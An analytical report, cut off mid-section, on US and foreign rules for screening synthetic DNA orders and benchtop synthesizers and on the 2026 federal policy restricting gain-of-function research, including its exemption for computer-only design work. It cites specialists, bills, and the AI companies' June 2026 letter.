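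The 2024 framework covered the sale of DNA synthesis machines. A manufacturer could find out who was buying a machine, but had less control over what the owner did with it years later or who used it next. Under the 2026 policy, the machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, so each job is in effect treated as an order. Some laboratories need to work without an internet connection, and the policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

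The rule applies only to new machines. Gronvall, one of three specialists the magazine *Science* asked about the policy, objected to this limit and worries that people could still misuse the many benchtop machines already in use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarized the specialists' reactions for Chinese readers. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back but doesn't require them to, so the protection will grow only as fast as laboratories replace their equipment.

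### NIST's new job

Most of the policy depends on work that NIST has yet to finish. The agency is to write the standards for screening and for verifying screeners, and to maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it. It will also "red-team" screeners and suppliers by sending them test cases, as an adversary might, to see what they miss. Such tests are the best way to measure missed matches, which a supplier can't count from its ordinary orders.

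EBRC (2025), an engineering biology research consortium, told the government in its comments on the May 2025 order that NIST already had a set of test data for screening software. It said that evaluators had found the test set effective and that the industry generally supported what counted as a pass or a fail. But it added that the test set matched the industry's reading of the guidance in force at the time, which centered on regulated pathogens and toxins. A test built around that guidance checks whether software applies it correctly, so it can't show how the software would handle a harmful sequence that the guidance doesn't cover.

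In August 2026, the policy brief *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* recommended that the government build on NIST's "capability-based benchmarks", expand the American industry of independent screening companies and align its rules with international ISO standards. The November policy closely follows the first recommendation, and its demand for verified screeners should bring business to the independent companies. The brief also warned of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules. NIST will face that risk because it needs the industry's expertise to write a workable test.

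The larger worry is NIST's funding. The agency's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and EBRC had asked the government in 2025 to fund it for this work. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and that its funding is uncertain. A delay at NIST would hold up everyone else, because it must write the standard and then verify screeners before suppliers can use them. Universities would then have to decide how to buy DNA without a full list of certified suppliers. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the policy to create a great deal of work for universities' biosafety officers in any case.

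### What AI changes

Screening that compares orders with known harmful sequences works best when a new threat resembles an old one. This was long a safe assumption, because people who wanted a working gene generally had to copy one from nature or change it slightly. Gammack writes that AI now helps scientists create sequences that are longer, more complex and less obviously related to anything natural. Most of this work is good for medicine and agriculture, but it makes screening against a database of known threats less reliable.

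According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, a computer-based study in *Science* in October 2025 found that screening software missed some protein sequences that AI had redesigned. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the paper was published.

The quick repair is encouraging, but it also shows that screening software needs maintenance. The Hindustan Times article points out that a system that passes a test today may not be safe a year from now. Someone has to pay for regular updates, check that they work and make sure that suppliers install them. The 2024 framework gave no one that job, and a supplier could sign its declaration and then never update its software. NIST could do much of this work under the 2026 policy if it repeats its tests often enough to keep up with new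 design tools. Reviewing the policy every four years would be far too slow for this.

Other parts of the process change less. For example, suppliers can still find out who the customer is. If the sequence becomes a weaker clue, suppliers have to rely more on checking the customer. That is a reason to verify every customer, as the 2026 policy requires, and not only those whose orders the software has flagged.

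AI may also improve screening. The startup Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a *Wired* report listed by Homeland Security Newswire. That would suit benchtop machines that work offline. So far this is the company's claim about its own product, the kind that NIST's tests are supposed to check.

### From likeness to function

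The proposed way to screen unfamiliar sequences is a function check, which tries to predict what the molecule would do in a living thing, for example whether it would act as a toxin. Unlike a likeness check, which compares the order with a list, a function check does not depend on the sequence resembling anything on the list.

The US government's 2024 screening framework was due to change on 13 October 2026. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, described the change as a move from screening by resemblance to screening by function. Suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram noted that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to apply the new standard. The White House replaced the whole framework 23 days after the deadline.

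The guidance was hard to write because harmful function is harder to screen for than a matching sequence. A supplier can look up whether a sequence matches a regulated virus, and two suppliers with the same database should get the same answer. But suppliers have to predict function, and computer predictions about proteins are often wrong. Function also depends on context. A protein that helps a dangerous microbe survive may do the same for a harmless one, so a broad definition of harmful function would flag a lot of ordinary research. HHS had anticipated part of this difficulty in 2023, when it tied the wider search to information about "verified functions", but for many sequences nobody has done the experiments needed to verify them.

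A supplier also needs to be able to explain to a customer why it flagged an order. A biologist can check and respond to a claim that the order matches a regulated toxin. A score from a predictive model is harder to contest, and a legitimate customer may take the order elsewhere. Suppliers will therefore probably screen for both likeness and function for some time, using the list to catch known threats and predictions to send unfamiliar sequences to a reviewer.

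The 2026 policy gives this problem to NIST. NTI describes sequences of concern under the policy as stretches of DNA "linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins", a phrase broad enough to fit either approach. How far the United States moves toward screening by function will depend on the algorithm NIST adopts and what it includes in its tests. Leaving the definition to a technical agency, rather than fixing it in a law or a presidential order, lets the agency change it when the science changes, but suppliers can't yet know what they will have to detect by October 2027.

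### How specialists received the policy

Endy, Esvelt and Gronvall all welcomed the policy, with reservations. Endy thinks the real progress is that the government will verify screening instead of relying on voluntary compliance. Esvelt credits the government for at least starting to act and expects the policy to make DNA harder to misuse, but he finds some of its key wording vague.

Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She notes that the policy applies only in the United States and concentrates on synthetic DNA, which is not the only biosecurity concern. She would like more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in any pandemic. This is mainly an argument against relying on screening alone, since those measures would still help if screening failed and in natural outbreaks, which screening cannot prevent.

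One way to judge the policy in a few years would be against the 2030 targets proposed by Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, which are goals rather than forecasts. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers. They also want 90 percent of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. Meeting that target would still leave one supplier in ten failing. Legitimate customers should still be able to get genetic material cheaply and easily.

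The 2026 policy could help most with accuracy, since NIST will run the tests. It has less influence over how many companies screen, because it works through customers who receive federal money. Esvelt also pointed to this limit, and he hopes the policy will lead companies to screen all their customers, including those it does not cover.

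## Who must screen when no federal money is involved

The 2026 screening policy binds people and institutions that take federal money for life sciences. It calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI points out that it has no mechanism to enforce this. Bills that would extend screening to the rest of the market have been before Congress since January 2026. California passed its own law in September.

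### Why a funding condition leaves a gap

A funding condition works only because the government can withhold its money, so it cannot bind a drug company, a startup with private investors or a hobbyist who takes no federal money.

Buyers without federal funding make up a large part of the market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* lists drug companies among the main buyers of synthetic DNA, along with academic institutions and contract research and manufacturing firms. The estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding gives some idea of the gap, but it measures research rather than DNA orders. It also leaves out lone attackers, who have no research program.

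The funding condition affects suppliers only through their customers. A supplier that earns 40 percent of its revenue from federally funded laboratories would lose that revenue if it failed to get certified, but one with only private customers would lose nothing. Screening would cost the second supplier money without bringing in extra sales, and its customers have little reason to pay more for screening because the benefit goes to the public.

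Reputation gives some companies a reason to screen anyway. Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, argues that suppliers know their long-term success depends on public trust and on avoiding an incident that could lead to much harsher rules. That is probably true of large companies with established reputations, but a small firm competing on price has less to lose and can let others pay for prevention.

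Many suppliers serve both federally funded and private customers. They may find it simpler to screen everyone than to run two systems, but NTI reads the policy as not requiring them to screen private customers' orders.

### The industry's voluntary protocol

The main standard for suppliers outside the federal rule is the Harmonized Screening Protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which DNA companies formed in 2009. Members agree to screen both sequences and customers. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, the protocol sets common baselines for how close a match has to be, when to refer an order for further review and what records to keep. One purpose is to stop customers refused by one company from going to another with lower standards.

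Franz reports that the consortium's members account for most of the world's commercial capacity to make synthetic DNA. But they are a minority of the companies. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a global map of more than 700 known suppliers, only a small fraction of which have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without publicizing it, so the map doesn't show how many fail to screen.

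The protocol's weakness is that it relies on trust, and Gammack warns that one supplier's failure can undermine everyone else's work. A company that doesn't want to screen can stay out of the consortium without penalty under US federal law.

### The bills in Congress

On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The bill would directly regulate anyone who makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to people in the United States, and anyone who sells them synthesis machines. It would apply regardless of where the customer's money comes from, and foreign suppliers with American customers would also have to comply.

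The Commerce Department would have one year to write the regulations. It would have to:

- require suppliers to screen for sequences of concern and verify that their customers are legitimate;
- keep a list of those sequences, with a fast way to add new ones provisionally;
- set up a way for suppliers to submit information about suspect orders, with privacy protections, so that connections between orders at different companies can come to light;
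- audit suppliers and send them test orders at random intervals.

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, would develop the technical standards and evaluate screening methods. It would also research models that predict a sequence's function, to help keep the list current. The department would have to update the regulations at least every two years, twice as often as the 2026 policy requires a review.

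A supplier that failed an audit would get a grace period to correct the problem. After that, it could lose its approved status, and the attorney general could sue. A court could order it to stop the violation or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. The bill doesn't specify whether those limits apply to each violation.

In some respects the U.S. Senate bill is narrower than the 2026 policy. It does not expressly require suppliers to keep order records or report suspicious customers to the FBI, although the Commerce Department might add such duties. It authorizes no money for NIST's work. It covers only suppliers with customers in the United States, so an American company that sold only to foreign customers would be exempt.

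PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists the House counterpart, H.R. 10197, as introduced seven months later, on 31 August, and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. According to its official title, its purpose is to improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". This suggests it too would regulate trade rather than attach conditions to grants.

Both bills are bipartisan, and both were still pending on 12 November 2026, when NTI urged their sponsors to combine them. NTI wants the combined bill to cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, including their sales to foreign customers. Like the Senate bill, it would have the Commerce Department write the rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would test and verify the screeners, including with AI-designed sequences.

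NTI aims to have a bill enacted early in the next Congress. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then must be reintroduced. Even if a new bill passed in early 2027, regulations with a one-year deadline would not be due until 2028, after the funding condition takes full effect.

A more modest bill, H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, has advanced further. It passed the House and reached the Senate in July 2026. It would authorize $5 million a year for NIST's biosecurity work from 2027 to 2031, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025). It would not require anyone to screen. The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* promotes the bill as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation", through voluntary standards. The bill could help with NIST's uncertain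 funding but would leave the gap in screening coverage.

### California's law

Governor Newsom signed California's screening law on 30 September 2026. *AB 1864* (GovBuddy, 2026) bars companies from making synthetic DNA in California, or selling it to customers there, unless they follow the federal screening framework of September 2024 and post a public statement that they do. The same applies to makers of benchtop synthesizers. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $5,000 for each day a violation continues. At the maximum rate, penalties would reach the Senate bill's $750,000 limit after 150 days. The law places no duties on customers.

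Much of the 2024 framework is phrased as advice, but a California law makes its "should" provisions mandatory for suppliers. Provisions worded as "encouraged" remain optional. The law probably takes effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California bills signed the year before. From 13 October 2027, the framework's stricter second stage lowers the minimum length for screening from 200 nucleotides to 50.

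The White House replaced the framework 36 days after Newsom signed California's law. The law recognizes only the September 2024 version, and only the state legislature can change that. A supplier with federally funded customers in California will therefore have to obtain federal certification under the new policy and also declare that it follows the old one. The two overlap enough that a certified supplier should have little trouble meeting most of the state's requirements. A supplier that serves only private customers in California will have to screen for the first time, but it can use software that no outsider has tested.

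The bill's supporters wrote that the state health department would be able to adopt later federal guidelines, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864* (2026), but the final text does not give it that power. A fixed standard may also become outdated. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November that technical advances over the previous six months had already forced them to change their screening strategy.

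California's legislature passed an earlier bill in 2021 that would have required suppliers to join the industry consortium or show the state that their screening was at least as good. Newsom vetoed it. He objected to the way it funded a new state program and questioned whether a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best approach to an international problem. The 2026 law avoids the funding objection by relying on public statements and lawsuits instead of a new program. The objection to a patchwork still applies, though the California Senate Judiciary Committee concluded that the newer bill should not conflict with the constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate trade, because it treats companies inside and outside California alike.

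Two AI policy groups, Encode AI and Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it. The committee received no timely letters of opposition.

New York could be next to require screening. PolicyRisk's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers* (2025) shows that a bill by Assemblymember Alex Bores passed the state Assembly on 23 March 2026 and went to the Senate's health committee, where it remained in July.

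### The AI companies' letter

On 3 June 2026 a group of scientists, security specialists, former White House officials and technology executives published a letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins, also signed. Two policy organizations, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organized the letter.

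GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) says that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, and that the knowledge barriers that once kept people from obtaining biological weapons may erode. The signatories concede that the evidence about present-day threats is "genuinely mixed". But they argue that people can support screening whatever they think about AI, since the case for screening is much older than concerns about AI and the burden on legitimate research is small.

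The letter places unusual emphasis on record-keeping. If suppliers record every order and sequence, investigators can trace a threat that passed the initial screening, including one that is apparent only from several orders together. Traceability might also deter misuse. The signatories asked for more record-keeping than the Senate bill expressly requires.

They wanted Congress to act in the current session. They also suggested that states consider rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines, to avoid conflicting laws. California did roughly that, but the federal guidelines it chose soon went out of date.

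In their letter, the AI executives asked Congress to impose duties on DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines, but not on AI developers. A day earlier, President Trump had signed an AI order that did not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models. Compulsory DNA screening would cost AI companies almost nothing and might help them, because a chatbot's bad answer does less harm if a DNA supplier stops the next step.

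This self-interest is a reason to doubt that screening is all the government should require, but it doesn't invalidate the case for screening. Many of the signatories have no stake in an AI company, and DNA suppliers have asked for the same rules. Gammack thinks the Senate bill is a step in the right direction, although his company would be subject to it. He credits California for acting but wants national standards, because a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer. The letter also doesn't rule out AI regulation, since it describes the signatories as having a wide range of views on AI policy.

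### The cost for small suppliers

Compulsory screening could favor large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance staff and legal advice over many more orders than small ones can. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* supports screening but acknowledges that the rules could entrench the leading firms. It also warns that a government could shrink the market by requiring outside screening services before there are enough of them and reliable ways to test them.

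Hovde and colleagues find this concern largely unpersuasive. They argue that the market is fragmented and competitive, that low-cost screening tools are available, and that regulators can adapt the requirements to different kinds of business. One tool is open source, so even a small supplier can get it without paying for a license.

Their reply is convincing about software but less so about staff, because someone still has to investigate each match, and a firm with five employees may have nobody qualified to do it. The Senate bill would help somewhat by requiring the Commerce Department to offer technical assistance with ambiguous results. It would also let suppliers use a faster review for established institutions and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products.

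The limit on damages could matter more to a small firm. In the EU's proposal, described below, the maximum penalty depends on a company's revenue. A supplier with $2 million in yearly revenue would risk at most $100,000 under that proposal, but up to $750,000 under the Senate bill. A small supplier would have to take the larger figure seriously, even though a court could award much less and the grace period should protect a firm that makes an honest mistake.

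### Rules in the UK, the EU and New Zealand

Other governments have reached different stages. The table compares their measures with the American ones. Its entries for the three foreign jurisdictions come from *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, which describes their position in the first half of 2026.

| Measure | Binding? | Whom it covers | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
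| US 2026 screening policy | As a condition of funding | Recipients of federal life-science money, and through them their suppliers | Issued; in full force from October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | Yes, if passed | Suppliers and machine makers with customers in the United States | Pending |
| California's AB 1864 | Yes | Suppliers and machine makers that produce or sell in California | Signed September 2026 |
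| UK screening guidance | No | Suppliers and users of synthetic DNA and RNA | Published October 2024 |
| EU Biotech Act | Yes, if passed | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill | Yes, if passed | Private suppliers as well as public ones | Stalled |

The UK's guidance resembles the voluntary guidance that the US health department issued in 2023. Suppliers are supposed to check sequences and customers and look more closely at riskier orders. But the UK has no equivalent of the American funding condition, so a British university doesn't risk its grants by buying from a supplier that ignores the guidance.

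The EU's proposal goes furthest. It would apply to the whole market, whoever paid for the research, with penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue. National governments would audit suppliers according to risk, so a supplier in a country with few inspectors might face less scrutiny than a competitor elsewhere. Even so, this would be more auditing than the UK has now.

New Zealand's gene technology bill would make screening compulsory and leave the procedures to a regulator. Screening is a small part of the bill, which has been delayed because the governing coalition has been unable to agree on the provisions about genetically modified organisms.

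### Whether American rules would spread abroad

Supporters of compulsory screening argue that the United States could raise standards worldwide without a treaty because foreign suppliers want American customers. Franz expects that a rule for everyone who sells to US customers would effectively set global standards, including for Chinese companies. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* puts the US share of global synthetic DNA purchases at 30 to 40 percent and suggests that US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. These figures are rough because the market shares come from commercial research and vary with the products counted.

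China provides some support for the argument. It has no national screening guidance, yet two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the industry consortium and attest that they screen. Companies will therefore commit to screening without a law at home, but the American funding condition may not be what persuaded these two. They may have wanted the reputation that comes with membership, and their attestations don't prove that they screen.

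The estimate of half of global orders also depends on two assumptions. One is that the United States regulates its whole market, which it does not yet do. Until Congress acts, a foreign supplier that refuses to screen loses only its federally funded American customers. The other is that a supplier that screens for American customers will screen for everyone else. It might, if running separate systems is too much trouble. But it could also screen only American orders, and US officials would find it hard to check what a foreign company sells in its own country.

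Suppliers with no American customers would have no reason to change. Zakaria and colleagues find that many suppliers, especially in low- and middle-income countries, have no legal duty to screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the issue rather than because anyone opposes it. A screening rule tied to US market access could therefore cover most of the world's DNA production and still miss hundreds of small companies. These companies matter for security even if their share of sales is small, because a person with bad intentions needs only one willing supplier.

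National laws would reach those companies more directly, and a common technical standard would make such laws easier to write. The International Organization for Standardization already has one that covers screening, ISO 20688-2. If American certification followed it, a supplier could reuse much of its evidence in several countries, and governments without their own specialists could adopt tested requirements.

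## How rules for pathogen research treat designs made on a computer

Screening rules apply when someone buys synthetic DNA. Other rules, most of them older, cover which pathogens and toxins a scientist may possess and which experiments the government will pay for. Nearly all of these other rules apply only when there is a physical organism or a plan to make one. They mostly don't cover a dangerous design that exists only as a computer file, and in July 2026 the US government decided to keep it that way.

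### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975, bans its more than 180 member countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification. It covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production" and has no list of banned organisms, so the ban applies equally to a virus designed with AI and one found in nature. But the treaty has no inspectors, and it binds governments, which have to pass their own laws to bind their citizens.

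In 1990, the US Congress made it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. The maximum sentence is life in prison. Since 2001 it has also been a crime, with a sentence of up to 10 years, to possess an agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by research or another peaceful purpose.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) takes its definition of a biological agent from the weapons law. The definition covers microorganisms, infectious material and any "bioengineered, or synthesized component" of them that can cause harm, but not a sequence in a computer file. However, the weapons law also covers development and attempts, so prosecutors could probably use a design as evidence that someone was working toward a weapon, though they would still have to prove intent. The law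 gives well-meaning laboratories no guidance on which experiments are too risky.

### The list of select agents

Under the Federal Select Agent Program, prosecutors don't need to show that anyone wanted a weapon. The program covers several dozen pathogens and toxins, including the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run it because some agents harm people and others harm livestock or crops.

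A laboratory must register before possessing an agent on the list, and everyone with access must pass an FBI security check. Government inspectors visit the laboratory, which must report any theft, loss or release. It also needs advance approval for a few especially risky kinds of experiment. A person who knowingly possesses a select agent without registration can go to prison for up to five years. The government can also impose civil fines, which Congress originally capped at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution.

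A list is easy to apply because an agent is either on it or not, but it handles new organisms poorly for the same reason. The regulations partly correct for this by covering genetically modified select agents. The agencies can also add to the list, which they must review at least every two years. In 2021, for example, CDC added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. But an agency must be able to describe an organism before listing it. An entirely new virus designed on a computer would therefore start outside the program, even if it were more dangerous than anything on the list.

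Genetic material can count as a select agent before anyone has grown an organism from it. The regulations cover DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and genetic material that codes for the working form of a listed toxin and can be used to make it. The 2002 poliovirus experiment showed that a virus's genome can be enough to recreate the virus. These provisions apply only to physical molecules, so a scientist can keep the genome sequence of a listed virus on a laptop without registering.

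### The dual-use policies of 2012 to 2024

Much pathogen research is legal under both the weapons ban and the select agent rules but could still produce something dangerous. The government has dealt with this research mainly by attaching conditions to its funding.

The debate has centered on gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations often happen in nature, and most experiments that cause them are harmless. The controversy began when scientists created a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals.

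In 2012 the government told its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous agents. A 2014 policy gave similar duties to universities and other institutions. Federally funded scientists who worked with any of the 15 agents had to alert their institution to possible dual-use research, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services added rules for deciding whether to fund experiments like the one with bird flu. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the specialists Klotz and Koblentz considered the principles reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger.

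None of these policies was mainly about computers, but by 2022 the government's biosecurity advisory board was discussing software that could be used to work out how to make a pathogen spread faster, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times*.

The Biden administration merged the earlier rules into a single policy in May 2024. The policy's first category covered certain experiments with a longer list of agents, and its second covered work that could create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, but fewer than under a 2023 proposal.

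According to *Virologist Opinions*, an interview study, the 2024 policy had only a "limited discussion of in silico research", meaning research done entirely on a computer. The policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous agent. The 2026 policy replaced this advice with an explicit statement that computer-only work is generally not prohibited. The legal change is small, because the earlier advice was voluntary and President Trump ordered a replacement before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. But universities lost a federal recommendation they could have cited when asking a computational biologist to submit a project for review.

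### What the 2026 research policy prohibits

The 2026 research policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. To fall under the ban, research with a biological agent has to meet two tests. First, it must seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes, or carry a substantial risk of achieving one:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms", hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules;
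- disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or making a vaccine against it less effective;
- making it resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or has been eradicated.

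Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantial harm to a critical area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The harm can also come from an information hazard, which is knowledge that is dangerous if it spreads.

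The second test keeps the policy from banning much ordinary biology. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* describes AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria and are more than 90 percent similar to certain existing viruses. They seem to count as biological agents, because the definition covers anything that can harm a living organism, including a bacterium. Altering one to infect another strain of bacteria would change its host range, which is one of the seven outcomes. But the government could still fund the work unless the change could do serious harm to society.

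The policy also bars agencies from funding any life sciences research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. Before funding work in other countries, an agency must assess the risk and the quality of local oversight.

The ban applies only to federal funding. The policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must still check all their life sciences research, whoever pays for it, and report every year any privately funded work that is dangerous or borderline. The policy "strongly encourages" institutions without such money to set up equivalent oversight, and warns that not doing so may affect their chances of getting federal funds later.

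### Review, attestations and penalties

The policy calls a project "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research if it might meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research but doesn't clearly do so. Agencies may fund these projects after an independent review. Before applying for a grant, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project falls into either category. If it may, the scientist analyzes its risks and benefits with a committee at the institution that has at least five members who know the life sciences.

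If an agency is considering funding the project, the scientist and the committee must also write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. A single review body for the whole government then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. The review body's members will include government officials and specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. In an emergency, or for projects critical to national security, officials can request a review within 30 days.

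The review body must make sure that a project doesn't meet the definition of dangerous research, and the plan must include changes to the experiments if necessary. It can't approve dangerous research just because the scientists have taken precautions. Scientists whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

The penalties resemble those in the DNA screening policy and go up to a five-year ban on federal life sciences funding. A scientist who fails to recognize and report dangerous research can also lose funding, so an honest mistake is not necessarily a defense. Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of negative attestations, which are statements that a project is not dangerous.

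These rules give universities a reason to refer borderline projects for review, because an institution that wrongly decides against referral could lose its grants, while an unnecessary referral only takes time. If many institutions respond this way, the review body may struggle to meet its 90-day target, and scientists may avoid topics that need review.

### From a list to a judgment of risk

The government describes the policy as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a summary for a federation of scientific societies, Cobb (2026) writes that earlier frameworks were built around a limited list of regulated pathogens. That description fits the 2012 and 2014 policies, but it fits the 2024 policy less well because that policy's second category already depended on a pathogen's potential to cause a pandemic.

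The new risk-based approach has a clear advantage for computer-designed organisms because reviewers can object to a plan to make a new virus based on what the virus might do, even if it isn't on a list. The approach also covers dangerous changes to a pathogen that nobody had thought to list.

The drawback is that people have to predict the outcome of research. According to the policy, research has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would generally expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. Experts could reasonably disagree about which outcomes are likely enough to count, especially for a new design with no natural relative to compare it with. They must then judge whether the harm to society would be significant.

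Scientists criticized this vagueness soon after the policy came out. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, said the policy's implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). He had given the 2024 policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific in many ways than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought the new policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

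The American Society for Microbiology, now known as ASM, objected that the categories were too broad. It warned that shutting down research in them would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

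The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, describes the policy as a "single, clear standard" that isn't meant to impede basic or applied research. The text protects the development of essential medical products, but a footnote adds that reviewers should weigh the benefit of a medical countermeasure against the possible harm to society, without explaining how. A vaccine researcher therefore can't be sure that a medical purpose will be enough.

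Even the administrative duties are unclear in places. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that one part of the policy requires a review committee only at institutions whose federally funded research could be dangerous, while another requires one at every institution that receives federal life sciences funding. A small college that uses federal funding to study plant ecology would need a committee under the second requirement but probably not under the first.

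### The clause on computer-only research

The policy deals with in silico research in two sentences. It applies to proposals to create or modify a biological agent that came out of in silico research, if the agent would meet the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. It does not prohibit purely computational research, which includes developing models and software and using them to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves an entity of concern.

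The first sentence probably changes little, since a plan to build a dangerous virus would meet the definition whether a person or a computer had designed the virus. The sentence does rule out the argument that a design is exempt because it started on a computer.

The second sentence is more important. The drafters exempted both the development of general software and its use to design new agents. Under this clause, federally funded scientists could design a virus with several of the seven dangerous traits, as long as they had no plan to make it and no foreign partner of concern.

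| Federally funded project | Treatment under the 2026 policy |
| --- | --- |
| Developing a model that designs biological agents | Not prohibited |
| Designing a new agent on a computer, with no plan to make it | Not prohibited |
| Either of these with an entity of concern | Prohibited |
| Making a designed agent that meets the definition of dangerous research | Prohibited |
| Making a designed agent that might meet it | Allowed only after independent review |
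| Making a designed agent that could not seriously harm society | Outside both gain-of-function categories |

A project that isn't prohibited may still require paperwork. The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, the study of biological data by computer, and scientists must evaluate all life sciences research against the policy's categories. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) says that the policy applies to in silico research as well as to work with living organisms or in test tubes, while CITI Program emphasizes the exemption. Both readings can be correct, because a computational biologist may have to sign an attestation even though the government will fund the project.

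It is less certain whether some computational projects need independent review. The policy defines potentially dangerous research as research "with a biological agent", and a computer file isn't one, which suggests that no review is needed. But the policy also counts information hazards as harm to society, and a detailed design for a dangerous virus could be such a hazard. The clause establishes only that the work is not prohibited, so agencies will have to say whether it needs review.

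The exception for entities of concern makes sense as a way to keep federal money and expertise from rival countries, but it is a poor guide to biological risk because it depends on who does the work and where. The policy prohibits federal funding for an American biologist to model a harmless plant protein with a laboratory in a country of concern. If the same biologist used a federal grant to design a new human virus on a computer in the United States, with no such partner, the clause would not prohibit it.

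### Should computer-only research be exempt?

One argument for the exemption is that AI-generated biological designs may not be viable and may not present any real risk, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A committee reviewing them would have to estimate the danger of an organism that nobody has made, using predictions that may be wrong. If a scientist later applies for federal money to make the organism, reviewers will have a specific plan to judge, and the policy will apply.

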